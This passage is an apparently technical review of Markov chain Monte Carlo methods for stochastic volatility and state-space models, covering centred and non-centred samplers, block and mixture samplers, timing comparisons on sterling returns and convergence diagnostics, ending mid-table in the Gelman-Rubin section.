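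When observations are non-normal, the sampler has to propose blocks of states from an approximation. Long blocks are more likely to be rejected, but short blocks still depend strongly on neighbouring states. Shephard and Pitt choose the block boundaries at random in each sweep, because with fixed boundaries the states next to a boundary would always be updated separately from a neighbour they depend on, and would mix slowly.

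Persistence helps here because a more persistent path depends more on its own normal dynamics and less on the non-normal observations, so the normal approximation fits better. In simulations by Fearnhead and Sherlock, the acceptance rate stayed above 1% in every run for blocks of up to 400 dates when $\phi=0.8$, and for blocks of 2,500 when $\phi=0.99$.

The dependence between the path and the parameters remains. For a sampler that alternates between the two, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues give the lag-one autocorrelation of a parameter $\theta$ as

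$$r_1=1-\frac{\text{average variance of }\theta\text{ given the path and the data}}{\text{variance of }\theta\text{ given the data alone}} .$$

In the drifting-level model, a path of 100 levels determines $W$ to within about 14%. If the data alone leave $W$ uncertain by 50%, the autocorrelation is about 0.9 and the inefficiency factor is at least 19. More data wouldn't help, because a longer path also determines $W$ more precisely. One solution is to integrate out the path when drawing the parameters, as Kim and colleagues did for $\phi$ and $\sigma$ using the Kalman filter.

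### Centred and non-centred forms

A solution that takes less work is to write the same model in a different form. Suppose the hidden state fluctuates around an unknown average $\mu$. In the centred form, the state $x_t$ includes the average, and $y_t=x_t+\text{noise}$. In the non-centred form, the state $\tilde x_t=x_t-\mu$ fluctuates around zero, and $y_t=\mu+\tilde x_t+\text{noise}$. Both forms give the same forecasts but lead to different Gibbs samplers.

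With normal noise, known $\phi$, $\sigma$ and $V$, a flat prior on $\mu$ and a long series of $n$ dates, the data alone determine $\mu$ with variance of about $(S+V)/n$, where $S=\sigma^2/(1-\phi)^2$. Given the centred path, the variance is $S/n$, which is large when the path is persistent because it then stays away from $\mu$ for long stretches. Given the non-centred path, the variance is $V/n$, because subtracting the path from the data leaves only $\mu$ plus noise. The formula for $r_1$ then gives an autocorrelation of $V/(S+V)$ for the centred form and $S/(S+V)$ for the non-centred one.

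- **Sterling volatility** ($\phi=0.978$, $\sigma=0.158$, $V=4.93$). Here $S$ is about 50. The centred form has an autocorrelation of 0.09 and an inefficiency factor of 1.2, against 0.91 and 21 for the non-centred form.
- **A short-lived state** ($\phi=0.5$, $\sigma=0.3$, same noise). Now $S$ is 0.36. The centred form has an autocorrelation of 0.93 and a factor of 28, against 0.07 and 1.1 for the non-centred form.

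Both results assume that the sampler draws the whole path at once. With single-state updates, the gap can be much wider. On the sterling data, Kim and colleagues measured a factor of about 13 for the volatility level in the centred form and about 5,080 in the non-centred form. Pitt and Shephard also recommended centring when the average of the states is of interest. For the stochastic volatility model, where the noise is not normal, Fearnhead and Sherlock's approximation favours centring when $\phi>1-\sigma/\sqrt2$, which is 0.89 for the sterling value of $\sigma$. Consistent with this, the non-centred form mixed better in their simulations at $\phi=0.8$ and the centred form at 0.99.

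In this example the two autocorrelations add up to 1, so the better form's autocorrelation is at most 0.5. *On Gibbs Sampling for Structured Bayesian Models* (2021) gives the same bound for a simple two-level normal model, but notes that both rates can be close to 1 when the unknowns are vectors with general covariance matrices. A forecaster with several related series therefore can't count on either form to converge quickly. The forecaster can also mix the two forms by subtracting only a fraction of $\mu$ from the state. *Efficient data augmentation techniques for some classes of state space models* (2017) shows that the best fraction makes the draws of the average independent. This fraction is about 0.09 in the sterling example, which is nearly the centred form, but it depends on $\phi$ and $\sigma$, which the forecaster doesn't know in advance.

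With heavy-tailed noise, the centred sampler can lose geometric convergence. Suppose the noise is Cauchy and the current $\mu$ is very far from the data. The sampler then draws a path close to $\mu$, since extreme noise is more plausible than an extreme path. The next $\mu$ stays close to that path, so the data have little influence on where the chain moves. Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues warn that the centred sampler can be very unstable in such models. *Stability of the Gibbs Sampler for Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2007) relates the loss of geometric convergence to the tails of the errors and illustrates it with autoregressive states and Cauchy noise.

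### Why the theory seldom gave a run length

For a very small problem, theory does show how many steps are enough. In the growth example with two candidate values of $\phi$, the chain's next value is 0.5 with probability at least 4/7, whichever value it has now. After $n$ steps, the error in any probability is therefore at most $(3/7)^n$, which is below 1% after six steps.

The same argument works for a realistic posterior only if the chain's next moves from every point in some region overlap, and the chain provably keeps returning to that region. Someone has to derive both conditions by hand for each model. In their 2004 survey, Roberts and Rosenthal cite successes for a model of grouped observations, where 140 sweeps in one analysis and 3,415 in another were enough to bring the error below 1%. But in 1998 they had conceded that the derivation isn't feasible for most complicated, high-dimensional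 problems, and that the resulting bounds may be too large to be useful.

The Pitt–Shephard rate is much easier to compute, but it requires values of $\phi$ and $\sigma$, which the forecaster is trying to estimate. Kim and colleagues used estimates from a sampler that had already run for a million sweeps. The formula also leaves out the draws of the parameters. Researchers could use it to understand why single-move samplers were slow and which change would help, but not to decide when to stop sampling on a new data set.

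Proving that a sampler is geometrically ergodic does not establish how long to run it. Roberts and Rosenthal describe a target on the interval from 0 to 1 that has half its probability in a spike of width $10^{-100}$ and the rest spread evenly. A Metropolis sampler for this target is geometrically ergodic but would miss the spike in any feasible run, and its output would look like a perfect sample from a uniform distribution.

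Theory was more useful for tuning. For random-walk proposals in many dimensions, the most efficient step size gives an acceptance rate of about 23%, and rates between 15% and 50% are nearly as efficient. A programmer could apply this rule without knowing the posterior, although Roberts and Rosenthal caution that it can be far off when the unknowns are heavily correlated.

Since then, researchers have mostly made progress one model at a time. *Geometric ergodicity of Gibbs samplers for linear latent models* (2026) proves geometric ergodicity for one more family of models with hidden fields. In his 2023 lecture, Roberts wrote the usual average with the first $n$ draws discarded and added "How to choose n???" He listed the analysis of sampler output among the areas where little had changed since 1993. Applied forecasters had to judge convergence from the draws.

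## Controlled tests on stochastic volatility models

Researchers who couldn't calculate how fast a sampler converges could still measure it by running several samplers on the same data. They did this most thoroughly for the stochastic volatility model, comparing samplers on real returns and on data simulated with known parameters to see how closely each method recovered them.

### The model and its likelihood

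Written out in full, the model for a return $y_t$ is

$$y_t=\varepsilon_t\,e^{h_t/2},\qquad h_{t+1}=\mu+\phi(h_t-\mu)+\sigma\eta_t .$$

The shocks $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are independent standard normals. Each day, the log variance $h_t$ keeps a fraction $\phi$ of its distance from $\mu$ and receives a shock with standard deviation $\sigma$, the volatility of log-volatility. For sterling, where $\phi=0.978$ and $\sigma=0.158$, Kim and colleagues estimated $e^{\mu/2}=0.65$, so the daily return has a standard deviation of 0.65% when $h_t$ is at its average. This figure falls to about 0.44% when $h_t$ is one standard deviation below its average and rises to about 0.95% when $h_t$ is one above.

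Unlike in a GARCH model, the variance has its own shocks, so the forecaster can only estimate it. A rough Kalman filter calculation with the sterling estimates gives tomorrow's $h_t$ a standard deviation of about 0.44. The one-day forecast averages normal curves over this uncertainty, so it has fatter tails than a normal distribution.

The likelihood of a stochastic volatility model is an integral with as many dimensions as the series has observations (Broto and Ruiz, 2002, *Estimation Methods for Stochastic Volatility Models*). The Kalman filter cannot compute it exactly because $h_t$ changes the size of the shock to the return rather than adding to the return.

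The model became the standard test case because it is easy to simulate but hard to estimate. With only three parameters, it reproduces the alternation of calm and turbulent spells in financial returns. Andersen, Chung and Sørensen (1999), in *Efficient method of moments estimation of a stochastic volatility model*, call it an unofficial testing ground and list a dozen ways researchers had estimated it.

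The simplest method that uses the whole series is quasi-maximum likelihood. It takes the linear form $\log y_t^2=h_t+\log\varepsilon_t^2$ and treats the noise, which has mean −1.27 and variance 4.93, as normal, so that the Kalman filter can compute an approximate likelihood. This loses information because the true noise distribution is very lopsided, with a long left tail that arises because the logarithm of a tiny return is a large negative number. If the variance were constant, the quasi-likelihood estimate of its logarithm would have variance $4.93/n$, compared with $2/n$ for exact maximum likelihood, so the approximate method would need about two and a half times as many returns to be equally precise.

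### Updating one volatility or a block of them

Jacquier, Polson and Rossi (1994), in *Bayesian Analysis of Stochastic Volatility Models*, avoided the integral over the log variances $h_t$ by data augmentation, treating them as added variables and drawing them one date at a time. Given the log variances, the parameters are those of an ordinary regression of $h_{t+1}$ on $h_t$, so they are easy to draw.

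The density of one $h_t$ given everything else is proportional to the product of a normal density with variance $\sigma^2/(1+\phi^2)$, which comes from the two neighbouring log variances, and the density of the return $y_t$. This product isn't a standard distribution. *Bayesian Analysis of Stochastic Volatility Models with Fat-tails and Correlated Errors* (Jacquier, Polson and Rossi, 2003) explains how the 1994 sampler draws from it. The sampler works with the variance $e^{h_t}$, for which the return's factor has the form of an inverse-gamma density. It approximates the neighbours' factor with an inverse-gamma density of the same mean and variance, and multiplies this by the return's factor to get a proposal distribution. A rejection step discards about 20% of the proposals, and a Metropolis–Hastings step corrects for the remaining error and repeats the old value less than 1% of the time.

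Kim and colleagues wrote a faster version. Because $e^{-h}$ is convex in $h$, its tangent line never lies above it, so replacing $e^{-h_t}$ with this line in the density of the return gives an upper bound on that density. The bound times the neighbours' normal curve is another normal curve. The program draws from that curve and accepts the draw with probability equal to the ratio of the true density to the bound. It accepts more than 99.5% of draws on real financial data, but it still mixes about as slowly as the Pitt–Shephard rate implies.

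Shephard and Pitt's block sampler, published in 1997, updates a run of consecutive log variances together:

1. Choose a block of dates and hold the log variances on either side of it fixed.
2. Replace the log density of each return in the block with a quadratic approximation near the most probable path. Each return then acts like a normal observation of $h_t$.
3. Draw the whole block from the resulting linear normal model.
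4. Accept or reject the block with a Metropolis–Hastings step, which corrects for the approximation.

The quadratic is equivalent to an observation of $h_t$ with noise variance 2 for a return of one standard deviation and 0.22 for a return of three. Large returns are therefore much more informative about volatility than small ones, but quasi-maximum likelihood gives every return the same noise variance of 4.93.

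### Drawing every volatility at once

Kim and colleagues drew all the log variances together without rejecting any path. They used the same log-squared form as quasi-maximum likelihood, but replaced the single normal distribution for the noise with a mixture of seven normals. They chose the weights, means and variances by numerical optimisation so that the mixture closely matches the true density of $\log\varepsilon_t^2$. These values don't depend on the data or the parameters, so the optimisation only has to be done once.

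| Weight | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0073 | −11.40 | 5.80 |
| 0.00002 | −9.84 | 5.18 |
| 0.1056 | −5.24 | 2.61 |
| 0.2575 | −2.36 | 1.26 |
| 0.3400 | −0.65 | 0.64 |
| 0.2457 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 0.0440 | 1.51 | 0.17 |

The mixture makes the model conditionally Gaussian, with an indicator for each date that records which of the seven distributions the noise came from. One sweep of this *mixture sampler* has these steps:

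1. Given the indicators and parameters, draw the whole path $h_{1:T}$ jointly with a simulation smoother.
2. Given the path, draw each indicator separately. Its probability is proportional to the component's weight times its density at $\log y_t^2-h_t$.
3. Given the path, draw $\phi$, $\sigma$ and $\mu$ from their conditional distributions, as in the single-move sampler.

If a return is three standard deviations in size, $\log\varepsilon_t^2$ is 2.2. The program then picks the component with mean 1.51 about 77% of the time, and the smoother gives the return a lot of weight because that component's noise variance is only 0.17. If a return is a twelfth of a standard deviation, $\log\varepsilon_t^2$ is −5, and the program picks the component with mean −5.24 about 82% of the time.

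The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the program adds 0.001 to every squared return before taking logarithms. For sterling returns measured in per cent, a typical squared return is about 0.4, so the addition noticeably affects only days when the rate hardly moved.

The path and $\sigma$ still depend on each other, as the path and $W$ did in the drifting-level model. A path of 946 log variances determines $\sigma$ to within about 2.3%, whereas the data alone leave it uncertain by about 20%. Successive draws of $\sigma$ should therefore have a correlation of about 0.987 by the formula of Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues. This implies an inefficiency factor of nearly 150, close to the 155 that Kim and colleagues measured.

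They therefore used the Kalman filter to integrate out the path and $\mu$, given the indicators, before drawing $\phi$ and $\sigma$. The *integration sampler* proposes a new pair $(\phi,\sigma^2)$ and accepts or rejects it using the resulting likelihood. Then it draws $\mu$ and the path together given the new pair, and finally the indicators. The proposal is a normal distribution with its mean and covariance taken from a preliminary run of 200 draws, except that the program doubles the covariance to make the proposal wide enough.

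The draws still come from a slightly wrong posterior, because the mixture isn't exactly the distribution of $\log\varepsilon_t^2$. Kim and colleagues corrected this with importance weights. For each draw, the weight is the true density of the returns given the path, divided by their density under the mixture:

$$w=\frac{\prod_t p(y_t\mid h_t)}{\prod_t\sum_{i=1}^{7}q_i\,N(y_t^*\mid h_t+m_i,\,v_i^2)},\qquad y_t^*=\log(y_t^2+0.001),$$

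where $q_i$, $m_i$ and $v_i^2$ are the numbers in the table. A weighted average of the draws then estimates the exact posterior mean. The weights also undo the effect of the added 0.001, because the numerator uses the original returns.

This correction takes little computation because both densities are simple to evaluate. In the sterling test, the logarithms of the weights had a standard deviation of about 1. If the draws had been independent, such weights would have reduced the effective sample size to about 37% of the number of draws. But when the draws of a parameter are already dependent and the weights are unrelated to it, the weights add only about 1.7 to its inefficiency factor. Reweighting barely changed the estimates. The estimate of $e^{\mu/2}$ moved from 0.648 to 0.649, compared with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1.

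Sandmann and Koopman (1996), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Stochastic Volatility Models*, objected that no finite mixture of normals can match the tail of this distribution. They are right about the far left tail, where normal densities fall too fast. The mismatch seems to matter little here, because Kim and colleagues found that adding components made hardly any difference, and their reweighted results agree with those of the single-move sampler, which uses no mixture.

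### Timings on the sterling data

Kim and colleagues ran the samplers on the 946 sterling–dollar returns, using a 200 MHz Pentium Pro. They ran the single-move sampler for a million sweeps after a burn-in of 50,000, which used nearly all of the 2.1 billion numbers that their random number generator could produce before repeating itself. The table shows each sampler's inefficiency factors and timings. The last column is the product of the factor for $\sigma$ and the time per sweep.

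| Sampler | Factor for $\phi$ | Factor for $\sigma$ | Factor for $e^{\mu/2}$ | Seconds per 100 sweeps | Seconds per independent draw of $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-move | 164 | 387 | 13 | 0.58 | 2.3 |
| Mixture | 30 | 155 | 4.3 | 2.05 | 3.2 |
| Integration | 9.9 | 16 | 1.4 | 3.45 | 0.56 |
| Integration, reweighted | 11 | 15 | 1.6 | 4.04 | 0.60 |

For $\sigma$, the integration sampler is 24 times as efficient per sweep as the single-move sampler, but each sweep takes six times as long, so it is only about four times as efficient per unit of computing time. The mixture sampler draws the whole path at once, yet it is slower than the single-move sampler for $\sigma$. For the average level of volatility, the integration sampler saves only a third of the time.

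These ratios probably understate the advantage of joint sampling. Kim and colleagues note that they had optimised the single-move code for this one model, while the other programs were much more general. They also timed their own single-move algorithm, not the 1994 one by Jacquier and colleagues. They judged the 1994 method considerably slower than a general-purpose alternative that took about ten times as much work per draw as their single-move algorithm. A forecaster in 1998 who replaced the 1994 sampler with the integration sampler would therefore have gained much more than a factor of four.

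By the 1% rule, the single-move sampler needs about 39,000 sweeps for $\sigma$, which take just under four minutes. The integration sampler needs about 1,600 sweeps, which take just under one minute. Either was practical for a single forecast, but re-estimating the model on each of 250 past trading days would have taken nearly 16 hours with the single-move sampler and about 4 hours with the integration sampler.

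The results were similar for other currencies. The factor for $\sigma$ fell from 293 with the single-move sampler to 12 with the reweighted integration sampler for the German mark, from 676 to 36 for the yen, and from 231 to 15 for the Swiss franc. The yen had the most persistent volatility of the three, with $\phi=0.98$, and the highest factors with both samplers.

Jacquier and colleagues took a more favourable view of single-move sampling in their 2003 article, which extends the method to more elaborate models. They reported a relative numerical efficiency of 1/9 for $\sigma$ on weekly US share returns. Their measure is a ratio of standard errors, not of variances, so this corresponds to an inefficiency factor of about 80, not 9. The true factor may be higher, because they counted correlations only between draws up to 100 sweeps apart, whereas Kim and colleagues went up to 4,000 for $\sigma$.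 Jacquier and colleagues used 100,000 draws, which took about half an hour on a 400 MHz workstation, and even a factor of 200 would leave the equivalent of 500 independent draws. Both groups' practical conclusions are therefore reasonable, since the single-move sampler can give accurate answers in a long run but wastes most of the computation.

Broto and Ruiz wrote in 2002 that researchers had seldom used the 1994 algorithm in applications because it required so much computation. They also noted that Jacquier and colleagues themselves first removed autocorrelation and monthly effects from the returns to limit the number of parameters. This also leaves uncertainty about those effects out of the forecast.

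All these comparisons measured how well the samplers estimate parameters, not how well they estimate forecasts. As with the autoregression, slow mixing probably matters less for a one-day forecast, because the forecast depends only weakly on $\sigma$, the parameter that mixes most slowly.

### Interweaving and later software

A later remedy keeps the simple parameter draws of the mixture sampler but does them twice. The centred path $h_t$ almost determines $\sigma$. The non-centred path $\tilde h_t=(h_t-\mu)/\sigma$ has a shock variance of 1 whatever $\sigma$ is, so it leaves the data to determine $\sigma$. In 2011 Yaming Yu and Xiao-Li Meng proposed interweaving the two forms, and Gregor Kastner and Sylvia Frühwirth-Schnatter applied the idea to stochastic volatility in 2014. Each sweep works as follows:

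1. Draw the path jointly, using the mixture.
2. Draw the parameters given the centred path.
3. Convert the path to non-centred form with the new parameters.
4. Draw the parameters again, given the non-centred path and the data.
5. Convert the path back with the latest parameters.

The program draws the path only once, so the extra steps add little computing time. A rough calculation for the sterling data shows why they help. Given the non-centred path, the returns determine $\sigma$ to within about 0.01, a third of its posterior standard deviation. By the formula used above, a sampler based on this form alone would have an autocorrelation of about 0.9 for $\sigma$ and an inefficiency factor of about 18. The integration sampler's factor is close to this, at 16, but that sampler needs a proposal distribution to be fitted first. The centred draw does better when $\sigma$ is large, and interweaving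 uses both draws, so the user doesn't have to choose between them.

Kastner's R package stochvol made this sampler available to people who don't write their own. The accompanying article, *Dealing with Stochastic Volatility in Time Series Using the R Package stochvol*, covers forecasting and predictive densities as well as estimation. Block updates also remain a current choice, since Fearnhead and Sherlock (2025) recommend them for models in which only the observation equation is awkward, which include the stochastic volatility model.

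### Recovering known parameters

Inefficiency factors measure how much information a chain gives about its target, but they don't show whether the resulting estimates are accurate. In 1994, Jacquier and colleagues tested accuracy by simulating series from the stochastic volatility model, estimating the parameters by several methods and comparing the errors. Their Bayesian estimate was the posterior mean from MCMC.

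They used nine sets of parameters, combining $\phi$ of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 with squared coefficients of variation of 10, 1 and 0.1 for the volatility. The squared coefficient of variation is the variance of $e^{h_t}$ divided by the square of its mean, which equals $\exp\{\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)\}-1$. The sterling estimates give about 0.8, and most studies of real returns found values near 1. They simulated series of 500 observations, and also tried one set of parameters with 2,000.

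Jacquier and colleagues reported in their abstract that the Bayesian estimates of both the parameters and the hidden variances outperformed those from quasi-maximum likelihood and the method of moments. The method of moments chooses parameters so that the model's theoretical averages, such as the mean absolute return, match those in the data.

Sandmann and Koopman repeated the design with 500 simulated series per setting. They ran quasi-maximum likelihood again and added their own method, Monte Carlo likelihood, which starts from a normal approximation to the likelihood and uses importance sampling to estimate the correction for non-normal noise. The table shows root mean squared errors at $\phi=0.9$ with 500 observations, calculated from the errors they published. The MCMC errors are those reported by Jacquier and colleagues.

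| Variation in volatility | True $\sigma$ | Quasi-ML, $\phi$ | Monte Carlo likelihood, $\phi$ | MCMC, $\phi$ | Quasi-ML, $\sigma$ | Monte Carlo likelihood, $\sigma$ | MCMC, $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.675 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.363 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

When volatility varies by a realistic amount, the errors of quasi-maximum likelihood are three to four times those of MCMC. When it varies a great deal, the errors are much closer, and MCMC is no better than quasi-maximum likelihood for $\sigma$. When it hardly varies, every method does poorly because the data look almost the same as data with constant variance. MCMC still has a much smaller error for $\phi$ than the likelihood methods, probably because the maximum of a nearly flat likelihood can be anywhere,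 whereas a posterior mean averages over the plausible values. Even so, the average MCMC estimate of $\phi$ was too low, at 0.78.

Sandmann and Koopman also reported much smaller errors for the model's intercept, $(1-\phi)\mu$, than MCMC gave. That comparison is unfair, because their errors for the intercept are too small to be consistent with their errors for $\phi$. They appear to have calculated the intercept using the true $\phi$.

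They also found quasi-maximum likelihood inefficient, but not nearly as bad as the original experiment had reported. F. Jay Breidt and Alicia Carriquiry had found the same in 1996. They suggested that Jacquier and colleagues might have used poor starting values. The difference is modest in the middle row of the table, where the original errors, which Andersen and colleagues reproduce, were 0.22 for $\phi$ and 0.27 for $\sigma$, compared with 0.19 and 0.22 in the rerun. MCMC would keep a clear lead with either set of figures.

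### Rivals that matched MCMC

Quasi-maximum likelihood was a weak benchmark for MCMC because it replaces the likelihood with a poor approximation. Danielsson (1994), in a comment on *Bayesian Analysis of Stochastic Volatility Models*, ran a stronger test by comparing MCMC with simulated maximum likelihood, which uses the true likelihood. The two methods gave very similar results on both real and simulated data.

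Simulated maximum likelihood estimates the likelihood integral directly by importance sampling. The basic version simulates many variance paths from the model, averages the density of the returns over those paths, and searches for the parameters that maximise this average. *Estimation of the Stochastic Volatility Models by Simulated Maximum Likelihood* describes this version as very inefficient because few simulated paths resemble the true one. An accelerated version adapts the simulated paths to the data.

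Broto and Ruiz note that Danielsson's case rested on a single experiment, with $\phi=0.9$, $\sigma=0.363$ and 2,000 observations. They also cite evidence Shephard presented in 2000 that the weights in typical importance samplers for this model may have infinite variance, which would invalidate the usual standard errors for the likelihood estimate. Still, the methods agreed closely on real data. For 2,022 daily returns on the S&P 500 index, MCMC and simulated maximum likelihood both gave $\phi=0.97$ and $\sigma=0.15$, and Monte Carlo likelihood gave 0.96 and 0.16.

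Sandmann and Koopman's program was also faster, taking 58 seconds on the S&P 500 data, compared with 5 minutes 59 seconds for Danielsson's on the same computer. In earlier timings that they cite, the 1994 MCMC sampler took about two-thirds as long as Danielsson's program, which suggests that it would have needed about four minutes. Their program was fast partly because it used only five simulated paths for each likelihood estimate, which they considered sufficient. In their test with a true $\sigma$ of 0.26, the average estimate was 0.233 with five paths and 0.256 with twenty, so using five paths biased the estimate downward by about 10%.

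Andersen and colleagues tested the efficient method of moments, which doesn't use the model's likelihood. It fits a GARCH model to the data, then searches for stochastic volatility parameters that generate simulated data best fitted by the same GARCH parameters. The next table gives the root mean squared errors from their comparison at $\phi=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.363$. The MCMC and quasi-maximum likelihood rows come from the 1994 experiment, and the row for the ordinary method of moments comes from an earlier study by Andersen and Sørensen.

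| Method | $\phi$, 500 observations | $\sigma$, 500 observations | $\phi$, 2,000 observations | $\sigma$, 2,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-maximum likelihood | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Method of moments | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Efficient method of moments | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| MCMC | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The table overstates how well the method of moments performed at 500 observations because it omits the 342 of 1,342 attempts that produced no estimate. The efficient method had no such failures, and with 4,000 observations its errors fell to 0.018 for $\phi$ and 0.033 for $\sigma$.

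Moshe Fridman and Lawrence Harris computed the likelihood by numerical integration and had errors of 0.05 and 0.08 with 500 observations, almost the same as MCMC. Andersen and colleagues concluded that efficient estimation of this model was a solved problem, and that researchers should turn to the question of whether their methods could handle more realistic models.

That seems a fair reading of the evidence on parameter estimates. For forecasting, MCMC still has the advantage of including parameter uncertainty, which a plug-in forecast from maximum likelihood estimates alone ignores. With 500 observations, the typical error in a $\sigma$ of 0.363 is 0.07, so that uncertainty isn't negligible.

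### When the model is wrong

In all these experiments, the researchers simulated data from the same model they estimated. Such tests can reveal programming errors and chains that miss part of the posterior. Jacquier and colleagues argued in 2003 that these tests are better evidence of convergence than autocorrelations, since a chain stuck in one region can have low autocorrelation. But the tests cannot show how a method performs when real returns break the model's assumptions.

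Jacquier and colleagues simulated 500 series of 1,000 observations in which the return shocks had a Student-t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom. They then fitted both the basic model and a version with Student-t shocks, which uses a variance multiplier for each date.

| | True value | Basic model, average estimate | Student-t model, average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\phi$ | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
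| $\sigma$ | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Average variance (thousandths) | 0.90 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

The basic model can account for an unusually large return only by raising the variance on that day, so it estimates volatility as more variable and less persistent than it is. At $\phi=0.91$ a volatility shock halves in about 7 days instead of 14, so a forecaster using the basic model would expect turbulence to fade too quickly, even if the sampler had converged perfectly.

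The basic model also estimated volatility less accurately. Its average error in the standard deviation $e^{h_t/2}$ was 26%, compared with 21% for the Student-t model. On the days with the largest variance multipliers, the errors were 31% and 24%. When they simulated data with normal shocks, the Student-t model did about as well as the basic one.

The normal model appears to be a poor fit for the sterling–dollar rate, on which Kim and colleagues had timed their samplers. Jacquier and Polson (1999) called the model clearly misspecified for this rate in a *Comment* on an article by Durbin and Koopman. In the 2003 article, the odds in favour of Student-t shocks over normal ones were about 30 million to 1, based on 2,613 daily sterling returns from 1980 to 1990. The odds also favoured Student-t shocks for the German mark, by about 50,000 to 1, but favoured normal shocks for the Canadian dollar,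 by about 4 to 1.

In their shorter sterling series, by contrast, Kim and colleagues had found that the basic model coped well with large moves and failed worst on days when the rate barely changed. The two findings are compatible, because a Student-t distribution puts more probability both near zero and far from it than a normal distribution with the same variance.

Very small returns cause trouble for methods that take logarithms. Sandmann and Koopman simulated series with a true $\sigma$ of 0.26 in which a tenth of the returns were exactly zero, and replaced each zero with a small number. Quasi-maximum likelihood gave average estimates of $\sigma$ between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the number chosen. Monte Carlo likelihood gave 0.37 to 0.41, which is closer but still much too high. Jacquier and Polson doubted that adding a small value to the returns solves the problem. The single-move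 sampler doesn't take logarithms of returns, so it needs no such adjustment, although a large share of exact zeros is still inconsistent with the model.

The choice between normal and Student-t shocks changes volatility forecasts. Jacquier and colleagues estimated both models on data ending on 23 September 1985, when the sterling–dollar rate moved sharply, and forecast the standard deviation of returns for the following weeks. With normal shocks, the move raised the estimate of the persistent log variance, so the forecasts stayed high for a long time. With Student-t shocks, a one-day multiplier that doesn't carry over to later days accounted for part of the move, and the forecasts were markedly lower.

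## Convergence checks and errors found later

In the early 1990s, forecasters mostly judged convergence by looking at plots of the draws. Cowles and Carlin (1996), in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Convergence Diagnostics*, describe a once-popular check from Gelfand and Smith, who accepted a sampler when density estimates from sweeps about five apart differed by less than the width of a thick felt-tip pen. A slow sampler passes this check easily because it hardly moves in five sweeps. Numerical checks soon replaced visual ones, but they also use only the draws, so they can't detect a region that no chain has visited.

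### Burn-in and run length

The number of sweeps a forecaster keeps usually matters more than the number of early sweeps discarded as burn-in. Suppose a chain has an inefficiency factor of 100 and starts 10 posterior standard deviations from the centre. With no burn-in, the starting point shifts the average of 100,000 draws by about 0.005 standard deviations, while the ordinary simulation error is 0.032. With only 1,000 draws the shift is 0.5, but burn-in wouldn't make that run reliable, since 1,000 draws are equivalent to only ten independent ones.

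In *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Geyer (1992) thought that discarding the first 1% or 2% of a run would usually be enough, and that a forecaster should discard more only if the autocorrelations or a plot of the draws suggested slow mixing.

John Geweke proposed a formal check that needs only one chain. Geweke (1991), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Posterior Moments*, which appeared in a conference volume in 1992, compares the average of a quantity $g$ over an early stretch $A$ of the run with its average over a late stretch $B$:

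$$z=\frac{\bar g_A-\bar g_B}{\sqrt{\hat S_A/n_A+\hat S_B/n_B}} .$$

He suggested the first 10% of the sweeps for $A$ and the last 50% for $B$. $\hat S$ estimates the variance of $g$ times its inefficiency factor, so the denominator allows for dependence between draws. If the chain has converged, $z$ is approximately standard normal in a long run, and a value beyond about 2 in either direction suggests that it has not.

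For example, a run might have 10,000 sweeps for a parameter with a posterior standard deviation of 1 and an inefficiency factor of 20. If the early average is 0.30 and the late average is 0.10, the standard error of the difference is 0.155 and $z$ is 1.3, which is no cause for alarm. A program that treated the draws as independent would compute a $z$ of 5.8. The check therefore depends heavily on $\hat S$, which is hard to estimate for the slow chains the forecaster is worried about.

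Adrian Raftery and Steven Lewis published a rule in 1992 that gives a run length directly. The user picks a quantile, say the 2.5% point of a parameter, and a tolerance, say that the estimated probability below that point should be within 0.5 percentage points of 2.5% with 95% confidence. Independent draws would need a sample of 3,746. The program then does the following with a pilot run:

1. Replace each draw with 1 if it falls below the estimated 2.5% point and 0 otherwise.
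2. Keep only every $k$th value, with $k$ just large enough that the zeros and ones behave like a two-state Markov chain.
3. Estimate the two switching probabilities, and calculate from them the burn-in and the run length.

Suppose the chain enters the tail on 0.5% of the sweeps that start outside it and leaves on 19.5% of those that start inside. If each sweep is recorded as one when the chain is in the tail and zero otherwise, successive values have a correlation of 0.8 and the inefficiency factor is 9. The forecaster then needs about 34,000 sweeps after a burn-in of 31.

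As Cowles and Carlin point out, the rule oddly requires more draws for the median than for an extreme quantile, here about ten times as many. This is because the tolerance is on the probability, and half a percentage point corresponds to a shift of only 0.013 standard deviations near the median of a normal distribution, compared with 0.086 at the 2.5% point. The required number also depends on the pilot run. When Cowles and Carlin applied the rule to five chains for the same target, the number of sweeps required for the median ranged from 40,000 to 80,000.

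### Comparing several chains

Gelman and Rubin (1992), in *Inference from Iterative Simulation Using Multiple Sequences*, recommended running several chains from starting points more spread out than the posterior. If the starting points still affect the chains, the chains' averages differ by more than expected from the variation within each chain.

Run $m$ chains for $2n$ sweeps each and discard the first half. For each quantity of interest, let $W$ be the average of the $m$ within-chain variances, and let $B/n$ be the variance of the $m$ chain averages. Then calculate

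$$\hat V=\frac{n-1}{n}\,W+\left(1+\frac1m\right)\frac Bn,\qquad \hat R=\sqrt{\hat V/W}.$$

Early in a run, $W$ is too small because no chain has covered the whole posterior, and $\hat V$ is too large because the starting points were spread out. The two estimates approach each other as the chains mix, and $\hat R$ falls towards 1.

Cowles and Carlin published enough detail about one of their tests to let readers work through it. The target was a three-dimensional normal distribution with correlations of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.98, and the unknown examined here had a true mean of 0 and variance of 25. They ran five chains for 1,000 sweeps and kept the last 500. The variances below are calculated from their standard errors.

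| Chain | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.74 | 28.3 |
| 2 | −0.89 | 12.2 |
| 3 | −0.82 | 26.7 |
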